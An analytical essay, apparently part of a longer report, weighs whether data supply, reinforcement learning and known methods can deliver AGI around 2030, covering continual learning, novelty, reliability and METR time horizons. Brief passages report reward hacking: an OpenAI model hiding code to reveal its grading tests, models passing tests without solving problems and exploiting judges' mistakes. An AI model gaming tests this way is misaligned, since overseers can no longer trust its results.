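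If this pattern held for 80 trillion tokens, the best run would train a model with 20 trillion parameters on about five passes through the data, or 400 trillion tokens in total. That would take 4.8 × 10²⁸ FLOP, almost exactly the limit that Villalobos and colleagues estimated. The agreement is encouraging but weak evidence, because this model would have more than 50,000 times as many parameters as the largest in Chai and Xiong's main experiment, which had 361 million.

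Repeating a very large dataset might also help less than repeating a smaller one. A commenter on *Slowdown After 2028* suspects that very large datasets already repeat the same ideas in different words, so another pass adds little. Another replies that text contains so many rare things that a model trained on trillions of tokens may have seen some of them only a handful of times, and would still learn from seeing them again. Neither claim has been tested at frontier scale.

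Repeating training text harms sparse models more than dense ones. In experiments by Jha and colleagues, small dense models could train on the same text eight times with little harm, whereas repetition began to harm sparse models at four passes and had erased their advantage over dense ones by 32. Stronger measures against memorisation helped. When part of the network's output was randomly masked during training, sparse models beat dense ones even after more than 64 passes, though no measure made repeated text as good as fresh text. A shortage of text would therefore reduce the efficiency advantage of sparse models.

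Developers can repeat some text more often than the rest. GPT-3's training made 3.4 passes through Wikipedia but less than one through its web crawl. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026), by researchers at Apple and ITU, finds that a developer can use scarce text 15 to 20 times if they mix it with plenty of other text. This helps with a rare language or a specialised field, but it adds little to the total amount of training data because the developer still needs the other text.

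### Spending computation to save data

Kim and colleagues asked how well a model could learn from a fixed amount of text with unlimited computation. They used 200 million tokens and models 15 to 140 times larger than the 20-to-1 rule recommends. To prevent overfitting, they made weight decay, which pulls parameters towards zero, up to 30 times stronger than usual. They also trained several models separately on the same text and averaged their predictions. Five such models did as well as the usual training method would have with 3.75 times as much text. They estimated that the gain would approach 5.17-fold with ever more and larger models.

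This gain adds to the gain from repetition, which the ordinary recipe already included. If it held at full scale, it would raise an effective stock of 300 trillion tokens to more than 1,000 trillion, enough to train a dense model with 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP. However, the largest text collection in the experiments had 1.6 billion tokens, 1/50,000 of 80 trillion.

The method's five models also took roughly 10,000 times as much computation as one pass through the same text with a model of the recommended size. One such pass through 80 trillion tokens takes about 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP, so a developer with 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP could use only 100 times as much and would get only part of the gain.

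### Pictures, video and hired writers

Images and video add less data than their file sizes suggest. Villalobos and colleagues count one image, or one second of video, as about 30 tokens. They estimate that the web holds the equivalent of 300 trillion tokens in images and 1,350 trillion in video before filtering, and consider this too little to prevent a shortage. Developers also need better ways to train models on video, since a frame conveys less meaning than a paragraph. Computer code is easier to use. Muennighoff and colleagues replaced half of a model's training text with code without making it worse at ordinary language, but frontier developers already train on a lot of code.

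A company could also pay people to write. Ten million people typing for eight hours a day would produce about 70 trillion words a year, roughly doubling the stock of distinct usable text, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars. An industry that invests almost $1 trillion a year might just be able to afford this. But the number of tokens needed grows with the square root of compute, so doubling the text would support a training run with only four times as much compute.

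Models can write text far more cheaply than people can. In 2024, OpenAI's models alone were reportedly producing 100 billion words a day, or about 36 trillion a year. The difficulty is making this text useful for training.

### Training on model output

In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) found that indiscriminate training on model output causes irreversible defects, which they called model collapse. A model's output tends to contain fewer rare facts and unusual phrasings than its training text. If the next model is trained only on this output, some of them are missing from its training data, and its own output contains even fewer. Over several generations, the text becomes more uniform and less realistic.

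Developers can avoid this by keeping human text in the mixture. Kim and colleagues trained a small model, had it generate text, and then trained a new model of the same size on that text and the original human text. The new model clearly outperformed the old one, even though the process added no new facts. This is probably because two models trained separately learn different patterns from the same text, and the second model combined both sets of patterns.

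In a related approach, *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) trains a model to produce new text that stays faithful to a fixed human source, and rewards text that is still useful to the model in training. The paper reports that performance keeps improving where training on the human text alone levels off.

Both methods get more out of human text, but they can't teach a model anything that is neither in the text nor inferable from it. That requires information from outside the text, which a program that checks answers can provide.

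### Practice with checked answers

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards repeats a short cycle. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used a typical version for mathematics:

1. A program draws 48 problems from a set of about 53,000 with known answers.
2. The model makes 16 attempts at each problem, with up to about 12,000 tokens of reasoning and 2,000 for the solution.
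3. A checking program scores each attempt.
4. The training program subtracts the average score for the problem from the score of each attempt. If a correct answer scores 1, a wrong one scores 0 and four of the 16 attempts are correct, each correct attempt gets +0.75 and each wrong one −0.25.
5. The training program adjusts the model's parameters to make the tokens in above-average attempts more likely and those in below-average attempts less likely. It limits the size of each change so that a few lucky attempts can't distort the model.
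6. The adjusted model starts on the next problems.

The longest run repeated this cycle about 7,400 times. If all 16 attempts at a problem succeed, or all fail, every difference from the average is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. Training therefore needs problems that the model solves on some attempts but not others.

Developers can also save the correct solutions and use them as ordinary training text, including for other models. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, developers have trained reasoning models on millions of self-generated chains of reasoning with verified steps. A good collection can be much smaller. *Slowdown After 2028* describes an experiment in which 1,000 worked solutions brought ordinary models to about the level of models trained with reinforcement learning.

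A model can learn something new from its own attempts in this process because a program, not the model, decides which are right. Suppose the model solves a problem once in 16 tries but can't recognise the correct solution. Training it on all 16 attempts would mostly reinforce what it already does. If a program identifies the correct one, training on that attempt adds information the model lacked, and the next version can succeed more often. That version may then solve harder problems, and its correct solutions provide more training data. DeepMind's AlphaZero mastered board games in much this way by playing against itself, with the rules determining who had won.

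A check provides information only about what it tests. If it covers only the final answer, it also rewards faulty reasoning that happens to reach the right answer. A coding model may learn to pass the tests without solving the problem. But its programs still have to pass, so errors can't build up as freely as when models train on one another's unchecked output.

### Returns to reinforcement learning

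The error in pretraining falls along a power law, but a pass rate can't rise above 100%. Khatri and colleagues found that it followed an S-shaped curve:

pass rate = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

Here R₀ is the starting pass rate, C is the compute used for reinforcement learning, and A is the ceiling that the pass rate approaches. C_mid is the compute needed for half the total gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. If B is 1, 90% of the gain takes nine times C_mid and 99% takes 99 times, after which more compute on the same problems can add only the remaining 1%.

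The curve was predictable enough that the team accurately forecast one run's results up to 100,000 hours of chip time from its first 50,000. The curve's ceiling depended on the method. In one experiment, doing the arithmetic in the network's last layer at higher precision raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%.

A better base model helps too. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024, since updated), a survey, reports that the larger of Khatri's two models matched and then surpassed the smaller one with a sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute. The formula applies to a fixed model and a fixed set of problems, and developers can change both. Its ceiling is therefore a reason to keep supplying harder problems and better base models, but it doesn't show that the approach has a final limit.

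These experiments are small by frontier standards. Even if the chips ran at full speed, 100,000 chip-hours would come to about 10²⁴ FLOP, a 500th of Grok 4's total. No public study shows whether the same curve describes the largest runs, where reinforcement learning now probably takes more than half the compute.

The philosopher Toby Ord raises a different objection, that reinforcement learning yields very little information per FLOP. In Khatri's set-up, a model may write 14,000 tokens to find out whether one answer is right, which is at most one bit of information. In pretraining, it can typically learn a bit or more from every token. Reinforcement learning can therefore provide less than a ten-thousandth as much information for a similar amount of computation. If only one attempt in 1,000 succeeds, each result carries about a hundredth of a bit on average. Longer tasks make this worse,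 because a million tokens of work may still end in a single pass or fail.

But some bits are much more useful than others. Much of what a model learns from a web page is names, wording and other details it will rarely need, while a test result is about the skill the developer wants. DeepSeek's R1-Zero became a capable reasoning model through reinforcement learning that used only 3.75% as much compute as its pretraining. Ord's argument is a stronger objection to using reinforcement learning to teach a large body of new knowledge, which would take an enormous amount of compute. Reinforcement learning works best on a base model that already has most of the knowledge a task requires.

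### Does practice create new abilities?

Some researchers suspect that reinforcement learning mostly elicits abilities that the base model already has. *Slowdown After 2028* describes their main evidence. The model trained with reinforcement learning does better when each model gets one attempt at a problem. But when they get many attempts and need only one success, the base model overtakes it within 8 to 400 attempts, depending on the benchmark. With more reinforcement learning, the base model needed fewer attempts to overtake. On this view, reinforcement learning makes a model produce its best solutions more often but somewhat reduces the variety of its attempts, and the trained model still won't solve problems that the base model can't solve in hundreds of attempts.

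This may not be a firm limit, for several reasons. With hundreds of attempts, a base model can reach some correct answers by luck. Training in these experiments also lasted only 150 to 450 steps, compared with 7,400 in Khatri's longest run. AlphaZero shows that reinforcement learning can create abilities, though in games with fixed rules that it could play as often as its developers liked. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra solved 98% of the hardest FrontierMath problems, a result that is hard to explain by better selection alone. But OpenAI also credits pretraining for that result, so outsiders can't tell how much reinforcement learning added.

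For the scenario, this distinction matters mainly for tasks that the base model never solves. A base model that solves a task once in 400 attempts is useless to an employer who can't tell which attempt was right. Practice that raises its success rate to nine in ten makes it useful as a worker, even if it already had some form of the ability. But if the base model never solves a task, practice has no successes to reinforce, so developers have to break the task into easier steps, provide human solutions or improve the base model.

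### The supply of practice tasks

A model can practice mathematics with only questions and answers. To practice office or laboratory work, it needs an environment in which it can act, such as a copy of a software project or a simulated company with files and email, and a reliable way to score the outcome. Somebody has to build each environment and check it for ways the model could cheat. Once a model always succeeds in an environment, it has nothing left to learn there.

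A rough calculation shows how many tasks a large run could use. Suppose a developer devotes half the compute of a run the size of Grok 4's to reinforcement learning, using a model with 200 billion active parameters that averages 100,000 tokens per attempt. Generating an attempt and learning from it then takes about 1.6 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, so there is enough compute for about 1.6 billion attempts. If the model returns to each task ten times and makes 16 attempts each time, the developer needs about 10 million tasks, nearly 200 times as many as Khatri's team had.

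At $1,000 each, the tasks would cost $10 billion, about as much as Anthropic spent on computation and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. A developer could reuse tasks across several models. Longer attempts would reduce the number of tasks needed, but longer tasks cost more to build. Data could still become a major expense. Epoch AI noted in its summary that leading laboratories had spent far less on data than on computation, and expected the balance to reverse if data ran short.

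Models can do much of this work. They can write programming exercises with tests, or turn an existing software project into a series of repair tasks. A developer can then run each task to see whether it works and discard those that are too easy or impossible. This keeps the cost per task low wherever a computer can do the checking.

Training on model-made data works much less well where nobody can check the results quickly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives creative writing, strategic planning and scientific hypotheses as examples, and warns that using model-made data in such fields risks model collapse. A developer can have another model judge the results, but the feedback is only as good as the judge, and the trained model may learn to exploit the judge's mistakes. Waiting for real outcomes is more reliable, but many take longer than a 90-day training run to appear. Models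 may therefore remain worse at such work even when data for everything else is plentiful.

### What each reading can use

Under the strict reading, a developer can use only data that somebody has already collected, and has chips for a run of at most 10²⁸ to 10²⁹ FLOP. If half of that compute goes to pretraining, a dense model needs about 130 to 410 trillion tokens, or two to five passes over 80 trillion unique tokens. A sparse model needs more than 300 trillion tokens even at the lower end of the compute range. That takes at least four passes, the point at which repetition begins to degrade sparse models. The supply of text is therefore tight but probably not a major obstacle.

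Practice tasks are a bigger problem. The strict reading allows a model's new attempts at existing problems, but excludes problems that people or models have yet to write. Mathematics and code provide many tasks, but most other jobs have far fewer ready-made environments. So under the strict reading, there is enough data only if practice on existing tasks carries over to nearly all cognitive work.

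The case that there is enough data is stronger on the trend reading, which allows developers to buy recordings and environments and to have models write new tasks. With these sources, the limit on human text at around 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP need not stop larger runs. This version of "available data" is plausible, though it too requires some transfer from tasks that a program can check to tasks that it can't.

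The public evidence for such transfer is still narrow. Khatri's models improved on a separate competition as well as on problems like those they had practised, but both tested mathematics. In 2025 *Slowdown After 2028* found no public evidence that the benefits extended far beyond competition mathematics and coding. Agents have since become better at messier work, as 80,000 Hours notes, but developers have also given them larger base models and more varied training, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from transfer.

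## Which abilities may need a new idea

More chips and data help only if the training method can use them to produce the ability a developer wants. Critics doubt that known methods can do this for continual learning, unfamiliar problems, learning from few examples, long and loosely defined work, reliability, and understanding how the physical world behaves. A weakness in today's models is by itself poor evidence that a new idea is needed, because the models of 2020 were weak at nearly everything. It matters more whether the weakness shrinks as developers refine and scale up existing methods.

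### Continual learning

Continual learning is a system's ability to learn lasting lessons from experience after it goes into use. A new employee does her job better in the sixth week than in the first because she has learned whom to ask and what her boss wants, without losing the skills she already had. Language models mostly can't do this. Developers set a model's parameters before releasing it, and using the model doesn't change them. The only new information it can then use is in its context window, the text it can take in at one time. When the conversation ends, the model loses whatever it worked out unless another program saves it.

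The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel based his case against imminent AGI mainly on models' inability to learn on the job, in a June 2025 essay (Dwarkesh Podcast, 2025). He had used Claude 4 Opus to rewrite automatically generated transcripts. It could do the work, but he couldn't get it to improve over time and learn his preferences, so he still hired a person. He thinks people are useful more for building up context and learning from their mistakes than for their raw intelligence. He wrote that if AI progress stopped that day, less than 25% of white-collar employment would disappear, and that more data about office tasks would make little difference.

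In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel noted that laboratories were paying to train specific skills into their models, such as making PowerPoint slides, and argued that this would be pointless if the models could soon learn on the job. The inference is weaker than it looks, because a company that expected continual learning in three years would still want to sell a model that can make slides this year.

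Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI news, replied in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning* that models could transform the economy without this ability, because companies would reorganise work around what the models can do. That may be true, but a system that depends on such reorganisation is not yet AGI. A reader's reply on the Dwarkesh Podcast site is more relevant to whether known methods are enough. The reader saw the gap as a matter of degree rather than kind, and suggested that ordinary fine-tuning with a little reinforcement learning would have solved Patel's transcript problem, though nobody had packaged this as an easy feature.

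#### Byrnes's argument

Steven Byrnes makes a stronger claim, that no amount of imitation can produce a continual learner. His argument in *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* (2026) can be set out in five premises and a conclusion:

1. A continual learner, such as a person, gains new understanding by changing the connections that do the thinking, over millions of small steps.
2. Imitation training teaches a model to produce what such a learner would produce.
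3. When the training ends, the developer freezes the model's parameters.
4. To keep behaving like the learner, the model must then reproduce the effect of millions of changes using only its activations, the temporary numbers it computes as it reads.
5. It can't, because each new token gets one pass through a fixed number of layers, and some ideas make sense only after several others.
6. So the model can imitate what the learner already knew, but not the learning.

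Byrnes illustrates the fifth premise with a thought experiment. Suppose a developer removes linear algebra, and everything that builds on it, from a model's training data, then puts several linear algebra textbooks in its context window. Byrnes predicts that the model could not answer difficult questions that go beyond the books. It would need to understand matrices before it could understand eigenvectors, and every sentence in the books would connect one unfamiliar concept to another. A human student would also find the first page unintelligible, but after some weeks her brain would have changed and she could read it, while the model would still read every page as if for the first time.

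A commenter on Byrnes's post objects that a model can take notes, and argues that written reasoning removes the limit on serial steps because each pass can use the conclusion of the last. The model also stores results for earlier tokens, which could serve much the same function as changed parameters. Reinforcement learning could teach it to write the explanations that help it most, though the commenter concedes that current models are bad at this. Byrnes answers that the notes only add more textbook material, and a good textbook already contains the helpful explanations.

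*Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives some evidence of how much written reasoning adds. It tested models on 43 benchmarks without letting them write out any reasoning. GPT-5.5 could answer questions that take people about three minutes, with 50% reliability. With reasoning and tools, the best models complete software tasks that take people many hours. The two sets of tasks differ, but it is clear that a model can do far more when it writes out its reasoning than it can in a single pass. But these tasks mostly use concepts that the model learned in pretraining, so they don't test Byrnes's claim about new concepts.

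Nobody has run the linear algebra experiment, although there is enough computing power to do it. 100,000 H100s could repeat a training run the size of Llama 3.1 405B's in under two weeks. The hard part would be removing from the training data a subject that most of physics, statistics and computer science uses. A smaller field with fewer connections to others would be easier to remove. If a capable model then mastered that field from books and its own notes, the result would be strong evidence against Byrnes's fifth premise.

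Byrnes's argument, even if it succeeds, applies only to models with frozen parameters. He says it doesn't cover a program that gathers new data and repeatedly retrains the model, which might or might not achieve continual learning. The argument gives defenders of the scenario a good reason not to rely on longer context windows alone, but it doesn't show that known methods fail.

#### Ways to learn with known methods

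Developers already have several partial substitutes for continual learning. A longer context window lets an agent use more of a project's material at once. External memory, such as a folder of notes, lets it recover facts and instructions weeks later. Both work without changing the model and are probably enough for learning a client's preferences or the layout of an office. They are less suited to a skill that the agent can't put into words, or to a body of knowledge so interconnected that no short extract makes sense on its own.

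Frequent retraining does change the model, and retraining on one worker's experience takes little compute. Training a model with 200 billion active parameters on 10 million tokens of records takes about 1.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, or eight hours on one H100 at 40% utilisation, though the model would have to be spread over many chips to fit in memory. But updates often damage older abilities, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Developers also have to decide which experience is worth learning from, because an agent that trains on its own mistakes may repeat them.

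Researchers are making such updates faster. In Doc-to-LoRA, which Sakana AI published in February 2026, a second network reads a document and immediately predicts a small set of changes to the model's parameters that would otherwise take thousands of training steps. Byrnes doesn't count this as real continual learning, but it may still be useful in a system that learns every night from the day's work.

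A laboratory could plan to build that system today. It would save the agent's experience, select the useful parts, mix them with old training data to limit forgetting, and fine-tune the model on the result. If a refined version works well enough, continual learning won't have required a breakthrough. Patel expected the first versions within a year or so and human-level continual learning after another 5 to 10 years. He compared this with how models since GPT-3 have gradually become better at learning from examples in the context window. His forecast makes AGI by 2030 less likely, but the progress he describes is closer to refinement than to a sudden discovery.

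Insiders also disagree. According to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever agreed with Patel, while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said there was some evidence that the problem was easier than it seemed. His colleague Sholto Douglas predicted that it would be solved in a satisfying way in 2026. Amodei and Douglas may have seen unpublished results, but they also have a commercial reason to sound confident.

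#### Learning from experience

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, objects to starting from human text. A language model learns to predict what a person would say. Sutton argues that an intelligent agent should instead predict what will happen, act in pursuit of a goal, and learn whenever its predictions turn out wrong. Language models don't learn this way while in use, and he expects that further scaling won't change that and that the field needs a different architecture. An agent that learned throughout its life wouldn't need a separate training phase.

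In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), Sutton and David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on AlphaGo, propose agents that would learn over months or years from a continuous stream of actions and observations. The agents' rewards would come from the environment, such as a student's exam results or a user's resting heart rate, rather than from a person's opinion of the agent's answer. Silver and Sutton argue that an agent trained mainly on human data can't go far beyond human knowledge, because some discoveries aren't in the data.

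Reinforcement learning with checked answers already meets part of this demand, since the model acts and finds out whether it succeeded. It doesn't provide learning that continues after release, with rewards that may take months to arrive. Silver and Sutton also thought existing technology, with well-chosen algorithms, was a strong enough foundation for their programme. Their paper is therefore an argument against relying on human text, and only partly against the scenario. Sutton's own position is harder to reconcile with known methods, because he doubts that a language model is a good place to start.

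Ordinary benchmarks can't settle the matter, because a model can get a high score without learning anything during the test. Continual Learning Bench, from *Beyond Static Intelligence* (Asawa, 2026), is the right kind of test. It measures a system's starting ability separately from its improvement with experience, then changes the environment to see whether the improvement survives. Agents are getting better at using their own notes within a task, but there is much less public evidence of improvement that lasts for months. Known methods would not be closing the gap if agents with good memory and regular retraining kept levelling off after a few days in a job while human beginners continued to improve, and if each new generation of models levelled off just as early.

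### Unfamiliar problems

Generalisation to unfamiliar problems means solving problems for which the training data contains no ready method. Skilled people do this fairly often, for example when a machine breaks in a way nobody has seen before. Byrnes argues that language models are good with concepts from their training data but bad at inventing and using new ones. He cites reports that models fall back on familiar ideas when a researcher is doing something really new, and that they fail more often in private software full of quirks not found on the internet. Training data now covers so much that a model can do a great deal before this weakness shows.

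The clearest public test is ARC-AGI-3, in which the model must work out the rules and goal of each small game by acting and observing what changes. People can solve all the games. In March 2026 the best frontier model scored 0.5%, according to ARC Prize. In September GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the Standard harness, the software that ARC Prize uses to run every company's model in the same way. The 99.9% that OpenAI announced came from a second harness, which used OpenAI's own features for managing context.

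Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that many researchers discount the higher score because rival developers couldn't use that software. The lower score, 62.7%, is the fair measure of progress since March. The higher score is also informative, because a developer trying to build AGI may use any software. The difference of 37 percentage points suggests that much of the remaining weakness came from limits on what the model could remember of its earlier reasoning. Developers can improve that memory without a new kind of network.

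ARC Prize notes that ARC-AGI-3's environments are closed and deterministic, so the same action in the same situation always has the same result, unlike in most of the real world. Developers also knew the format from March and could have trained on similar games. Even so, a rise this large within six months is hard to reconcile with the claim that known methods can't cope with novelty at all.

The March result also supports the sceptics a little, because models that had done well on many older tests scored almost zero on a new one. If the best models scored near zero on each new kind of test, and improved only after developers trained them for that format, developers would be filling in gaps one at a time. Doing well on the first attempt at several new kinds of test would be much better evidence of a model's general ability than another perfect score on ARC-AGI-3.

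### Learning from few examples

Sample efficiency is how few examples a learner needs to acquire a skill. Sutskever considers it a fundamental problem, and told the Dwarkesh Podcast in November 2025 that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". A teenager can learn to drive in a few dozen hours. Even a small model such as Qwen3-8B trains on nearly 8,000 times as many words as a person could read in 30 years. If Kim and colleagues' fivefold saving in data held at full scale, the model would still need more than 1,000 times as many words as that person could read.

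But pretraining may do some of what evolution did for the brain, so a human lifetime may be the wrong thing to compare it with. It may be better to compare a person and a trained model when both face a new task. Live Science reports that on ARC-AGI-3, GPT-6 Astra took 51.7% fewer actions per level than human players on average. It learned those games from less interaction than people needed, though it had been trained on far more text than a person reads.

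The gap therefore seems to be closing for simple skills that a model can learn within its context window. It is less clear whether the gap is closing for professions, where a trainee sees hundreds of varied cases and learns which details matter. A good test would use a field with its own conventions and almost no published text. Developers could give people and agents the same training materials and the same number of supervised cases. If agents needed a hundred times as many cases to reach the same standard, and larger models didn't reduce that number, learning from fewer cases would seem to require a new idea. The lack of that idea would be a major obstacle only if nobody could supply the extra cases, since a company can train many copies of a model on what one copy has learned.

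### Long and loosely defined work

AGI must be able to do work such as running a research project or a legal case, which requires keeping going for weeks, recovering from mistakes, and deciding along the way what a good result would be. The length of such work and the vagueness of its goals are separate difficulties, and the best-known measurements deal mainly with length.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures the length of the tasks that AI agents can complete, based on how long the tasks take humans. Skilled professionals attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs an agent six times on each task and fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the task's length for a human. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives the agent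 a 50% chance of success, and the 80% horizon is the length at which it gives an 80% chance. Both horizons are in human working time, and the agent itself usually finishes several times faster.

The 50% horizon has lately doubled about every four months, but METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable because the suite has too few tasks that long. Planned Obsolescence gives the example of Claude Opus 4.6, whose horizon METR estimated at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours.

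In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans and found that the horizon's doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But plausible systematic errors in those human times could move the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. ErnestScribbler also couldn't rule out that METR used stronger professionals for the harder tasks, which would bias the trend.

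Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and those that take 30, then rises steadily. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. This makes the rapid growth in time horizons in recent years more impressive, because it took place in the harder range. It is also a reason not to extend the trend to tasks of several weeks, for which there is no comparable data.

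Cheating also makes the horizon harder to measure. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model's horizon depended heavily on how METR counted attempts to cheat. In one case the model hid code in its early submissions to reveal the tests that would grade it. METR detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had tested with the same agent software.

#### Clean tasks and messy ones

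The main objection to treating METR's time horizons as a path to AGI is that each task is self-contained and has a result that a program can score. METR agrees that most jobs are not like this and reports that agents do substantially worse when people judge the whole result. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* notes that people nevertheless share METR's chart as evidence that AI may soon replace much of the knowledge workforce.

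Data from inside the laboratories gives a better idea of how agents handle messy work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that between March and October 2026, the share of real research tasks its agents completed without help rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% at writing code for the systems that run finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds that they still struggled with research judgement and planning experiments.

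The technologist Ramez Naam interpreted these figures pessimistically in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026). He calculated that agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after correcting the OpenAI figure for ambiguous instructions and faulty tools. Estimates made by converting general capability scores into METR's horizons would be 33 times as long for OpenAI and 41 times as long for Google. He also found that OpenAI's real-world horizon at 80% success grew much more slowly from June to October than METR's trend implied.

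Part of the gap comes from the way METR measures time. The professionals it times are new to each task, and Naam notes that an expert who knows the project may be up to ten times faster. Correcting for the full tenfold difference would reduce the gap to a factor of three or four. Researchers may also give agents harder work as the agents improve, which would make progress look slower. Naam's comparison still shows that a METR horizon does not measure the length of job an employer can give an agent.

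Slow progress doesn't necessarily mean that a new idea is needed. The odds that OpenAI's agents would complete a two-to-four-hour task nearly tripled in seven months, and the odds for longer tasks rose more than threefold. If long tasks required an ability that known methods can't produce, we would expect the longer tasks to fall further behind, but so far they haven't.

Judgement is harder to measure. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes longer and more open-ended tasks that METR added to its evaluations in November. In one task, models designed new tests of AI systems, which METR's researchers then assessed. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the researchers found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring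 philosophical arguments. But newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 had reached "borderline above the bar" on designing tests, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on this kind of work to remain hard to establish.

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026) found a similar division. Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on research questions from two unpublished papers. They did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results. A rerun of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol had much the same outcome. Two projects are too few to give a failure rate, but they show that an agent can complete the engineering and still answer the research question badly.

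Outside AI research, scores can be very low. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) tested agents on realistic work in 11 valuable fields, including finance, law, biology and chip design, and the best model scored 12%. Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi*, a Turkish article on the benchmark, reports that agents had up to eight hours for each task and that every model scored zero in law. Safety filters lowered some scores by blocking work in cybersecurity and biology. The benchmark's makers also wanted tasks that would be difficult for the best models, so future changes in the scores will be more informative than their current low level. Scores are much higher on OpenAI's own test of everyday tasks, such as planning meals and finding a kindergarten. HeadTopics' *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra scores higher on new everyday task benchmark* reports 80% for GPT-6 Astra,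 compared with 49.3% for a model from December 2025.

METR also studied research inside Anthropic for 11 weeks. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the company's benchmark scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, and that METR saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks that would prevent further progress. This is evidence that known methods could be enough, though benchmark scores would not reveal a bottleneck in judgement.

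Current evidence suggests that the gap in long and loosely defined work is closing, but more slowly than METR's original chart implies. That conclusion would change if success on OpenAI's four-to-eight-hour tasks stayed at around a third for a year while scores on clean tasks kept rising, with no sign that researchers were giving agents harder work. A similar stall in METR's ratings of open-ended designs would also be evidence against it.

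### Reliability

Reliability is the share of tasks of a given kind that a system completes correctly. AGI must match skilled humans, and in many jobs they are right far more than 80% of the time. Yann LeCun has long argued that models which write one token at a time can't manage this over long stretches. If each token has a probability *e* of taking the answer irrecoverably off course, and these errors are independent, the chance that an answer of *n* tokens stays correct is

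(1 − *e*)ⁿ.

With an error rate of one in 1,000 tokens, the chance that an answer contains no errors is 37% after 1,000 tokens and less than one in 20,000 after 10,000. LeCun concludes that refinement cannot fix the design, because this chance always falls exponentially with length.

The arithmetic is right, but real errors are not independent, and models can sometimes recover from them. Reasoning models often notice a mistake and go back, and they tend to do better when they write more. METR's results also don't look like the product of independent random errors. On tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 succeeded on every attempt at about a third of the tasks, failed every attempt at about another third, and had mixed results on the rest. More attempts would help with the tasks that had mixed results, but not with those it always failed.

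High reliability still seems a long way off. Naam puts Claude Mythos Preview's 80% horizon at about 4 hours, and METR's estimate of its 50% horizon is at least 16. A curve of METR's type through those two points is

chance of success = 16 / (16 + *t*),

where *t* is the task's length in hours. It falls below 99% for tasks longer than about ten minutes. This is only an illustration, because METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon. It would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken ones could distort the result.

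METR expects horizons at higher reliability to follow a similar trend to those at lower reliability. If the 99% horizon doubled every four months from ten minutes, it would reach a 40-hour working week in a little over two and a half years, which would fit the trend reading. But the calculation assumes clean tasks, and TechRadar reports that OpenAI's agents often hand in work that looks finished but needs substantial correction. Employers save little time if somebody has to check that work line by line.

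Known methods have steadily improved reliability on tasks that a program can check. A widening gap between the 50% and 80% horizons as models improve would be the best sign of a barrier, because it would mean that developers were making models able to do harder tasks without making them reliable at easier ones.

### The physical world

A model of the physical world lets a system predict how a situation will develop and how its own actions would change it. AGI, as defined here, doesn't have to control a robot, but an engineer or a laboratory scientist needs this ability even at a desk. LeCun's broader case against language models rests on the need for this ability. By the age of four, a child has been awake for about 16,000 hours and has taken in some 10¹⁴ bytes through the eyes, roughly the size of the text used to train Qwen3-8B. LeCun argues that people rarely write down most of what the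 child learns, such as how a cup tips over, so a language model can't learn it from text.

LeCun also thinks that training a model to predict every detail of a video is wasteful, because most details can't be predicted. He thinks a system should instead learn an abstract summary of a scene and predict how the summary will change, so that it can predict that a cup will fall without predicting every splash. It could then compare the likely results of several actions before choosing one. He left Meta to build systems of this kind.

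Counting raw bytes exaggerates the child's advantage, because one second of vision looks much like the next. People born blind learn how objects behave from far less sensory data. Frontier models now train on images too, and LeCun's 2022 prediction about the object on the moving table had proved wrong even for a model trained on text.

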